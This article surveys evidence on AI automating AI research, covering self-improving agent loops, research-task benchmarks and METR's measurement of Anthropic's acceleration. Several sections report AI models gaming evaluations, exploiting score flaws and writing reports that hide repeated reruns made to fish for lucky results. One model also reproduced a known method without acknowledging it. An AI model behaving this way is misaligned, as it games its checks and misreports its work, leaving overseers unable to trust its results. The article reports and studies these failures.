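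The dates also depend heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the single parameter for this assumption can move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The effect is large because small changes compound. Going from a time horizon of 27 hours to one of 100 working years takes about 13 doublings, or just under four years at a steady 3.6 months each. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, the total is just over two years, and if each takes 10 per cent more, it is more than seven. The paper argues that time horizons are too loosely defined to determine this parameter, and favours more direct measures of how much AI speeds up research.

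The AI Futures Project acknowledges that it based only some of the model's parameters on data and guessed the rest. An elaborate model lets readers see and change each guess, but the extra detail doesn't make the forecast more accurate than those guesses.

### Data that only the companies have

None of these models can show whether r is above 1 once AI does the research, because every estimate of r comes from periods when people did most of the research. They also cannot show whether extra AI researchers would run short of experiments, how far software is from its limits, or how much better than people AI could become at choosing research directions. More complicated equations would not help much. In Tadepalli's model, knowing the growth of efficiency exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, more than knowing all five other inputs together.

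AI companies hold much of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for the share of research spending that pays for running AI systems as researchers, one of the most direct indicators of how much work AI has taken over. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommend that companies track how they divide their compute, what share of their research budget they spend on computing rather than salaries, and how many researchers they employ. Governments could protect commercial secrets by collecting these figures confidentially and publishing only industry-wide totals.

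A company could also test the compute objection directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead. A survey would be cheaper still. Managers could estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If managers expect little gain from doubling researchers alone, adding a million AI researchers without more compute would probably not help much either.

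## Experiments with systems that change themselves

Besides modelling self-improvement, researchers have built small systems in which AI does the improving, so they can watch what happens in each round. These experiments can show whether the improvement speeds up, keeps going or levels off, and in nearly all of them it has levelled off within a single run. They cost far less than training a leading model, so they can't establish how fast a company's AI could improve itself.

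### Propose, score, keep

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) is the best-known system of this kind. A user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a second program that gives any attempt a numerical score. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It takes some of the better programs from a database of earlier attempts and puts them in a prompt.
2. Language models from Google's Gemini family rewrite them. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a stronger one supplies fewer but better ones.
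3. The evaluator runs and scores each new program.
4. The database stores the results, and an evolutionary algorithm decides which programs go into later prompts.

The loop imitates natural selection. Language models supply the mutations, and the evaluator is what *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls the "fitness function".

Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of them and improved on it in 20 per cent. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needed. A scheduling rule it found for Google's data centres recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that engineers had built one of its circuit designs into the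 next generation of Google's AI chips.

In one of the 2025 results, AlphaEvolve sped up the training of the Gemini models it runs on. It made a matrix calculation 23 per cent faster, which cut training time by 1 per cent. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, that saving equals about two days of progress. The calculation must have taken up only about 5 per cent of the training time, so even making it instantaneous would have saved no more than that. Each such saving happens only once, so AlphaEvolve would have to find about 180 of them a year to match the sixfold pace on its own.

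The evaluator can be slow as long as it is reliable. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to tighten the best upper bound on how fast the number of operations needed to multiply matrices grows with their size. Each candidate program ran for about five hours on one chip before producing a score. The researchers then recomputed the final answer in exact fractions to rule out rounding errors.

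### An agent that edits its own code

AlphaEvolve works on whatever program its user supplies. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had earlier proposed a "Gödel machine" that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove the rewrite would help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real software. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing.

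The system starts as a simple coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system picks a version of the agent, which reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. If the new version can still edit code, the system runs it on a coding test and adds it to an archive.

Every version in the archive had some chance of becoming the next parent, and versions with high scores or few offspring were more likely to be chosen. This let the system recover from setbacks. On SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from open-source projects, two versions in the line leading to the best agent scored lower than their parents.

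Over 80 rounds, the share of SWE-bench tasks that the agent solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14 to 38 per cent. On the full Polyglot set, which consists mostly of tasks not used for selection, the gain was smaller, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The new features included more precise file editing and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and picks the best.

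These features also worked with other models. The system had evolved its agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but when run with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the experiment with parts of the system removed. When the original agent, rather than its improved versions, wrote every modification, scores rose early but soon levelled off. When the system kept only its latest version, one bad rewrite made later progress harder.

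The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its language model, its tests, or the rules for keeping versions and choosing parents. Its designers imagine agents that rewrite their own training scripts, but they left that for later because training is expensive. Even without it, one SWE-bench run took about two weeks. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates each version by both its own score and how well its descendants perform.

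The design also depends on self-improvement being a coding task. Because the agent improves itself by editing its own code, a coding test measures the skill it needs. An agent that became better at writing poetry would not become better at rewriting itself. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the agent edit its improvement procedure as well. Among other things, the agents wrote a tool for tracking scores and a memory of what had worked.

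The team developed these agents on two tasks, predicting which research papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for simulated robots. It then moved them to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. With the improvement procedure frozen, agents with this experience reached an accuracy of 0.63 within 50 rounds, while inexperienced ones stayed at zero. Transferring only the part that proposes changes gave 0.62. This is good evidence that a system can learn how to make improvements and apply that skill in a new field.

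The advantage mostly disappeared in longer runs. When both groups could edit themselves for 200 rounds, they reached 0.64 and 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experience seems to have brought the agents to the plateau sooner without raising it much. In the S-curve formula, k went up but L hardly changed. The inexperienced agents' zeros also exaggerate the early gains, because they came partly from answers in the wrong format.

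### Whether the improved agent is a better improver

The most direct test of recursive self-improvement comes from the company Weco AI. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², in which one research agent rewrites the code of another. In eight days it proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, and the rewritten agent's average score on a set of AI research tasks rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's commercial agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. The rewritten agent also matched or beat the commercial one on four benchmarks that were not used to choose which rewrites to keep, including one on weather forecasting.

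However, the commercial agent proposed all 99 rewrites, so the evolving agent never rewrote itself. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test. Starting from the same half-evolved agent, they ran the loop three times with that agent proposing the rewrites and three times with the commercial agent proposing them. The final scores averaged 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The runs with the evolved agent came close to their final scores in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the commercial agent, but the team calls the result inconclusive because there were so few runs.

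Few studies try such a test. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 114 studies of self-improving systems, 90 of which described their own system as recursive self-improvement. Twenty-six of those 90 claimed that the improvement process itself had got better. Only four of the 26 compared an earlier and a later improver on the same starting system with the same budget.

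Improvers have to be compared from the same starting point because some systems are easier to improve than others. Suppose any improver adds 0.1 to system A's score and 0.8 to system B's. If the early improver works on A and the later one on B, the later one looks far better, although the two are equally good. In an ordinary self-improvement run, the system and its improver change together, so we can't tell from rising gains which of them is responsible.

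The later improver did better in three of the four proper tests, and the fourth gave mixed results. In one of the three, the updated improver added 7.2 points to a system and the original added 4.9. Improvers can therefore get better by at least one step, but self-sustaining acceleration would need a similar advantage in each generation.

### Models that write their own training data

While the agents above changed the code around a language model, SEAL, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, compare it to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam. The model reads a passage, lists things that follow from it, and trains on that list. It then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. If its answers have improved, reinforcement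 learning makes it more likely to write similar lists.

| Training material | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage itself | 33.5% |
| The model's own notes, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% |
| Notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% |
| The model's own notes, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% |

In a second experiment, a smaller model chose its own training settings for visual puzzles. It succeeded in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5 per cent), compared with 8 of 40 (20 per cent) without reinforcement learning. The attempts covered only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because they were solvable. With settings that people had tuned by hand, the model solved all eight.

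The model's notes overtook GPT-4.1's after two rounds of reinforcement learning, and further rounds added little. As the model trained on one passage after another, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse, though they never collapsed. Each rewrite took 30 to 45 seconds to test, even on a small model, and every passage needed a ready-made set of questions. A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), still limits the model to choosing training data and settings, which a fixed method then applies.

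### The precedent of Go

Board games are an older and much cleaner case. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone by playing against itself. On the third day it surpassed the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. It reached the level of that program's successor, AlphaGo Master, after 21 days, and had surpassed every earlier version by the end of its 40-day run.

DeepMind rated these three levels at about 3,740, 4,860 and 5,190 points. AlphaGo Zero needed three days to get from random moves to 3,740, another 18 days to gain the next 1,120 points and another 19 to gain the last 330. It levelled off under nearly ideal conditions. Winning or losing is a perfect measure of performance that takes almost no computation, and a program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength.

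Zhang and colleagues point out in *Hyperagents* that people had designed the learning algorithm and that it stayed the same throughout. Being good at Go did not help the program design a better neural network or a better way of learning. People made those improvements, and the next system, AlphaZero, extended the method to chess and shogi.

### Why a single run levels off

All of these systems have the same basic design.

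| System | What the loop changes | Score | What people fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | The network's weights | Wins and losses | Network design, learning algorithm |
| AlphaEvolve | A program | The user's evaluator | Language models, evaluator |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Coding tests | Language model, tests, choice of parents |
| SEAL | Training data, settings, weights | Answers to questions | Questions, training method |
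| Hyperagents | The agent's code, including how it improves itself | Tests in each field | Language models, tests, choice of parents |
| AIDE² | A research agent's code | Hidden results on research tasks | Language models, tasks, selection rule |

Each loop needs a score that a computer can produce on its own. Of the 90 studies in Chen and colleagues' main group, 65 are in areas where answers are easy to verify. A loop improves only what its score measures, and it can raise the score by exploiting flaws in the measurement instead of doing the task better. In all but two of the systems in the table, the underlying model never changes, so a run can at most bring out abilities the model already has.

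Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of AlphaEvolve-like systems, each with 100 rounds. The typical run found its best program about halfway through on competitive programming problems and about three-quarters of the way through on mathematical problems, a pattern they call "jackpot-then-flat". Only four to six edits separated the best program from the starting one. About 30 per cent of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same run, which gives some support to Salvaggio's view that closed loops keep returning to the same ideas. High scores sometimes failed to hold up. On one problem, a system's visible score rose while its result on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 rating points.

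Changing the model as well does not remove the limit. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current self-improvement "consistently saturates". One cause is that models trained on their own output gradually lose variety over generations, which would happen even if a model understood itself perfectly.

A curve that rises and then flattens can also appear when nothing has improved. Suppose a loop tries 99 changes, none of which helps, and measures each with some random error. The first change has a one-in-two chance of scoring higher than the original, the second has a one-in-three chance of getting the best score so far, and so on. On average, the loop accepts 4.2 changes as improvements (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100), half of them within the first 11 attempts. Chen and colleagues show that the best score rises by about 2.5 times the typical error. If that error is two points,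 the chart shows a gain of about five points and then a plateau.

AIDE² accepted seven rewrites in its main run, two in another run and four in a third. The average of 4.3 is almost exactly what chance would produce, so the number of accepted rewrites is no evidence of progress. The four outside benchmarks are much better evidence, because the evolved agents beat the original on all of them. But the final agent was the best on only two. The version from step 47 did better on the others, so the second half of the run may have added little.

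Running the whole loop again is the simplest protection against a lucky result, but only 22 per cent of the 90 studies tested the outcome of two or more runs. Sixty per cent evaluated the final system on fresh tasks, though this may be too high. Chen and colleagues used an AI assistant for most of the classification, and in a random sample that people checked, the share using fresh tasks was 45 per cent.

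### Carrying the gains into the next model

The Darwin Gödel Machine's evolved code still helped when a newer model replaced the old one, so some gains already pass from one generation to the next. But Anthropic's researchers made the newer model without the system's help. To produce a new S-curve of its own, the system would have to improve how models are trained, and the resulting model would have to be better at finding the next improvement.

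Some systems from late 2026 take steps in this direction. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes a loop that retrains the model itself, starting each round from the model the last round produced. The loop measures the gain per unit of added training data and declares a plateau when that gain stays below a threshold for several rounds. The system then changes what it measures, first diagnosing failures in more detail, then moving to harder versions of the task, and finally to related tasks. The system treats a plateau as a possible fault in the score and tries to start a new S-curve by replacing the score.

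The Red Queen Gödel Machine goes further by evolving its evaluators along with its agents. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) treats this as the logical conclusion of work on improving the evaluator. A system that edits its own evaluator can raise its score by making the test easier, so the Red Queen system checks each new evaluator against fixed objective or human judgements. *Recursa* (2026) instead improves its written instructions, skills and memory. Its designers describe extending this to the underlying models as "ongoing work".

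The compute needed for testing is the larger obstacle for leading models. AIDE² had to test 99 rewrites to keep seven, and each test took little compute. If each test of a new training method used 1 per cent of the compute of a full training run, 99 tests would use about as much as one full run. At 10 per cent, they would use about as much as ten. Smaller tests are feasible, but their results may not hold for large models, which is the compute objection again.

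One proposed solution is to skip the scoring. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) presents ELITE, an agent that reads code, reasons about which mechanisms would work together, and builds its successor without running the candidates on any tasks. If the same approach worked for training methods, it would save most of the compute. But there would then be no independent check on the changes, so an agent that misjudged one would pass the mistake on to its successor.

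## Tests of AI on AI research tasks

To improve leading models by itself, AI would have to do the work of AI researchers. That work includes improving results that a computer can score, choosing which experiments to run, and deciding which questions are worth investigating. Since 2025, several groups have tested AI models on each of these jobs and compared the results with people's. The best models outperform skilled people on tasks a computer can score but are still well behind them on open-ended questions.

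### Work with a fixed score

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

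The test runs on ordinary processors rather than AI chips, according to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speedup depends on how much waste the starting code contains, and that real training would not become 52 times as fast. On Google's own training code, which engineers had already tuned, AlphaEvolve saved 1 per cent. The comparison between models is more informative, and it shows the speedup doubling about every 2.7 months. The comparison with people is rougher, since someone given a week instead of a day might achieve well over a fourfold speedup.

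Gains are smaller where people have already removed most of the waste. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test in which models try to shorten the training of a small image classifier. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat the record of 1.98 seconds. Anthropic's later Claude Fable 5 did, but it also ranked highest for specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose.

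Another Anthropic project left more to AI agents. The agents had to find a way for a small model to teach a larger one which of two chat responses is better, while wasting as little of the larger model's ability as possible. The problem stands in for a future in which people supervise AI more capable than themselves. The score is 0 if the larger model does no better than the small one, and 1 if it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers. For example, if the small model were right 60 per cent of the time and the larger model, trained on correct answers, 80 per cent, a score of 0.23 would mean the larger model was right about 65 per cent of the time, and a score of 0.97 about 79 per cent.

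Two human researchers reached a score of 0.23 in a week. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work and at a computing cost of about $18,000. The copies shared a forum and could submit results for scoring. People chose the problem and the scoring method, but the agents designed every experiment.

The winning method did not transfer cleanly. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task, and then the results* reports that the method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics but only 0.47 on reviewing code. When Anthropic tried it on its production model Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was 0.5 points, indistinguishable from noise. The agents had worked on open models with at most four billion parameters, tended to exploit quirks of those models and their data, and repeatedly tried to game the evaluation. They therefore found it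 much easier to score well on a small version of the problem than to produce a method Anthropic could use.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the most careful comparison of models' research judgement so far. It aims to measure how well a model chooses experiments and learns from the results, separately from how well it writes code. The model under test never touches the code. It describes an experiment in words, a second AI (always Claude Opus 4.8) carries it out, and the model reads the report and decides what to try next. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100, a type of AI chip, or after 120 hours in total.

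The eight tasks include choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote them from scratch and keep the details secret, so that no model can have trained on them. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field before the tasks. The experts used the same AI coder but had no AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt.

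Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert to reach the same result (95 per cent range 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, including the computing, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt. Efficiency doubled every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

Scores on the same runs tell a calmer story. How far a model ends above or below the expert, regardless of the computing it used, has improved at a steady rate since 2023, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Both measurements can be right because progress within a run slows down. In this made-up example, the expert's final score counts as 1:

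| Hours of computing | Expert's score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The model's final score is only 10 per cent higher than the expert's, but it reached the expert's score in half the time, so it is twice as compute-efficient. Near the flat end of a curve, a small gain in quality takes a lot of computing. A company short of chips would care about the twofold saving. The score matters more to someone waiting for results that people could not get themselves, and it is improving more slowly than compute efficiency.

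Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions by how far they departed from published methods. None contained a component that was new to the literature, but the experts' submissions contained none either, so this may not be a limit specific to AI. About 72 per cent of the human entries combined known methods, 20 per cent tuned a known one and 8 per cent altered one. Forty hours on a single chip may be too little time for inventing a method to be worthwhile.

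The experts handled noisy data better. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, which matters little when scoring is fast and precise, as it was here. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54. The drop is not statistically significant with so few tasks, and 0.54 is a low estimate because the experts still had their scores. This test is still the closest the study comes to ordinary research, where people have to devise their own measure of progress.

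A researcher who can predict an experiment's outcome need not run it, so AI's ability to make such predictions bears on the compute objection to an intelligence explosion. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. They compared the models' error with two reference points: the error from guessing that the next score will equal the last one, and the random variation that nobody can predict. Since 2023, models have closed half the gap between the two. If progress follows the logistic curve fitted to the results, they will have closed 90 per cent of it by October 2030. This S-curve is better supported than most because its floor and ceiling were measured rather than estimated from the fit. But these were small experiments on a single chip, and the predictions that would save the most compute in AI research are about what will still work at a much larger scale.

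Anthropic has tested its models' judgement using its own researchers' work. It reviewed sessions from early 2026 in which a researcher and Claude were investigating an open problem, such as a training run that kept crashing, and picked out 129 moments at which the researcher took a wrong turn. It gave models the session up to that point and had them propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's proposal 51 per cent of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64 per cent of the time.

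The 64 per cent does not show that the model has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. At those rates, the judge would prefer the model's suggestions in more than half of all decisions only if researchers took wrong turns more than about two-thirds of the time. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to guess where they would have led. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent in five months is better evidence of progress because every model was tested on the same moments, though with 129 cases each figure could be off by several points.

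### Open-ended research

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether AI agents could invent something as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent training technique in which a model learns from its own past mistakes. Epoch AI chose two leading models that had never seen the technique and cut them off from the internet. It gave each model 3,000 hours of chip time and a metric to improve, but no hint of how to improve it.

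OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, or 35 per cent on a generous reading, but Sol's method also slowed training considerably. The part that worked seems to have come from earlier methods Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. When progress stalled, the models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a good one. Fable 5 described its reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol's report did not mention them. Owen and Bye point out that people would therefore have to check all the work of an AI researcher that reports results this way, which removes much of the benefit of having one.

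Newer models still fell short of the human paper, even though it was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the technique from memory, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it but stopped after several bad results. Fable 5 also failed to match the original when Epoch AI gave it the paper. At least for this technique, the models therefore fell short partly on ideas and partly on execution.

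Other groups have submitted AI-written papers to conferences. Sakana AI, the company behind the best-known system, submitted three of the system's manuscripts to a workshop in 2025, and one passed the acceptance threshold. But acceptance is a noisy measure. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, it found that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes.

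Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used better-informed judges in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, then asked the papers' authors to review the results. One question was how a language model's personas are structured and controlled. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 for their own running costs and extra money for chips.

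The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to handle logistics and to ask the agents to rewrite the papers more clearly. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed researchers beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

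The authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and close to their own early approaches, but the agents tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other, when its detectors failed, argued that no such detector could exist. Both finished with more than half of their running budget unused.

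The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts found and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of self-review. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither agent started over with a new approach. A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same failures, although Sol used up its budget in just over two days.

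The study is small and has some obvious sources of bias. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers in mind. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team have argued publicly that runaway self-improvement is not imminent. They also could not test Fable 5 properly, because Anthropic limits its abilities in frontier AI research. Still, the reviewers complained about basic matters such as the choice of data, and a more sympathetic reviewer would probably have rejected the papers too.

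Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to cheat, whereas Epoch AI did. One possible reason is that Epoch AI's agents were trying to raise a number. The agents writing papers had no such target, and they dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them.

### Judging which questions matter

A few studies test only how well models choose research questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. Guessing would be right half the time. Fable 5, the best model, agreed with experienced researchers on 60 per cent of the pairs, while the researchers' own accuracy was about 77 per cent. The experts agreed only after discussing their differences and dropping the cases they weren't confident about, so even people find these judgements hard.

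Adding more AI researchers does not seem to make up for weaker judgement. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes an experiment in which 936 agents ran their own studies for 12 weeks, choosing their hypotheses within broad themes set by people. In a blind comparison with recent human papers, the agents' work did better on rigour and clarity, but only 20 per cent of it introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89 per cent of the human papers.

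*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI research proposals with the papers that people in the same fields later published. The proposals fell well short of the human choices, and the performance of groups of agents up to 17 times larger levelled off far below the human level. The agents identified a field's general directions fairly well but were worse at turning a direction into the specific approach that researchers pursued. The test may underrate the agents because it counts a good proposal that no human had thought of as a miss. Still, the results support Tadepalli's objection to models that treat enough weak researchers as a substitute for a strong one.

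### People working with AI

The trials above replace the human researcher, but in practice people and AI have mostly worked together. In 2025 METR ran the best-known controlled test of that arrangement, in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 real tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for about five years on average. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task, and the tools were mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved about 20 per cent.

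The trial is now of historical interest as a measure of AI, because the tools have changed so much since. METR began a larger version in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Later trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Later trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

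METR did not present the later figures as a reliable estimate. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. The tasks on which AI helped most were therefore likely to be missing. METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, that its data gave only weak evidence of how much faster, and that it needed a different study design. The 2025 finding that developers misjudged the effect of AI on their own work by about 40 percentage points has held up better, and it is a reason for caution about surveys in which staff at AI companies estimate their own speedup.

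### Why cheap checking matters so much

Easily checked tasks suit reinforcement learning, but easy checking also helps after training, because it makes up for poor judgement. Suppose that one in ten of a model's ideas is good. If a test identifies good ideas perfectly and takes almost no effort, the model has a 90 per cent chance of finding a good idea within 22 attempts.

If the only test is the opinion of a judge that approves 60 per cent of good ideas and 40 per cent of bad ones, only 14 per cent of the approved ideas are good, barely better than picking at random. A judge that approves 77 per cent of good ideas and 23 per cent of bad ones raises the share to 27 per cent. People make up the rest of the difference by starting with better ideas and by noticing when a whole approach has failed.

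The loop is therefore already closed for some narrow problems, such as making a given piece of training code faster. It isn't closed for AI research as a whole, because people still choose the questions and decide which results to trust. How much that slows progress depends on how much of AI development needs such choices, and Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much does. If most of it consists of improving scores on established measures, models that cannot write a respectable conference paper could still do most of the work.

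Anthropic argues that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never acquires good research taste, because people would spend their time setting research directions, which is a small fraction of the work. But the work left to people would limit the total speedup (the Baumol effect). If choosing directions takes 5 per cent of the work, the result would be a one-off speedup of at most 20-fold, unless the human share continued to shrink.

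Jaffe and Sherburn's results suggest that it could, at least for choosing experiments. When they put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, the probability that improvements in research taste alone would set off an intelligence explosion rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that research taste improves as fast on a company's largest projects as on quick tasks that use one chip.

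A reliable AI judge of research would make the biggest difference, because companies could then train models on open questions the way they now train them on code. The AI reviewers' results in the study by Kirgis and colleagues hint that judging research may be easier than doing it. But both papers they reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. In the experiment with 936 agents, reviewers that read only the text missed errors that running the code revealed. Running the code can show that a result is wrong, but it is little help in judging whether the question was worth asking.

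## Measured acceleration inside AI companies

Only AI companies have the data to show how much faster they build AI when most of their staff use it all day, because tests on set research tasks cannot measure this. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to some of its records, and METR's staff worked on an assessment of the company's acceleration from 12 August to 29 October. METR concluded in its 5 November report that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from AI.

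### A steeper line since October 2025

Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with figures on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, merged code and spending on AI agents. METR staff also interviewed about 15 key employees. According to passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes from the report, the interviews did not cover particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld information in a few cases.

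The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Scores for the public models alone show the acceleration less clearly. As Mowshowitz notes, they are also consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. That reading is hard to defend once three unreleased models are included, which the Indian Express reports finished training between July and October 2026. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The result still depends on a handful of models from one year, and on an index whose points may not all represent equal gains.

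METR's overall judgement draws on more than the index and is less precise. METR estimates that the current pace is about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) reports that METR's team disagreed among themselves. They had reason to doubt a large acceleration because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on compute, so some other input would have had to grow remarkably fast to cause one.

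### Looking for the cause

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute did grow, but steady growth in compute produces steady progress, so compute could explain the acceleration only if its growth had sped up.

Published industry growth rates show how large that change would have to be. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, together they give a 30-fold gain. Doubling that pace would take a 900-fold gain, assuming index scores rise in step with the logarithm of the combined gain. If efficiency still improved only sixfold, compute would have to grow 150-fold in a year. No plausible correction to the assumption would bring that figure close to fivefold. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models also used modest training compute, which counts against compute as the cause.

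Before METR's report, some observers attributed the jump at Mythos Preview to compute. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd discusses the possibility that the model was a one-off result of an unusually large increase in compute that Anthropic could not repeat. The later internal models weaken that explanation because they stayed on the steeper trend line.

Compute could still explain the acceleration, because METR's published statement rules out only training compute. Companies also use compute for experiments, and more experiments could speed up algorithmic progress without any help from AI. Anthropic had the money for more experiments, since by Todd's figures its revenue was growing about tenfold a year.

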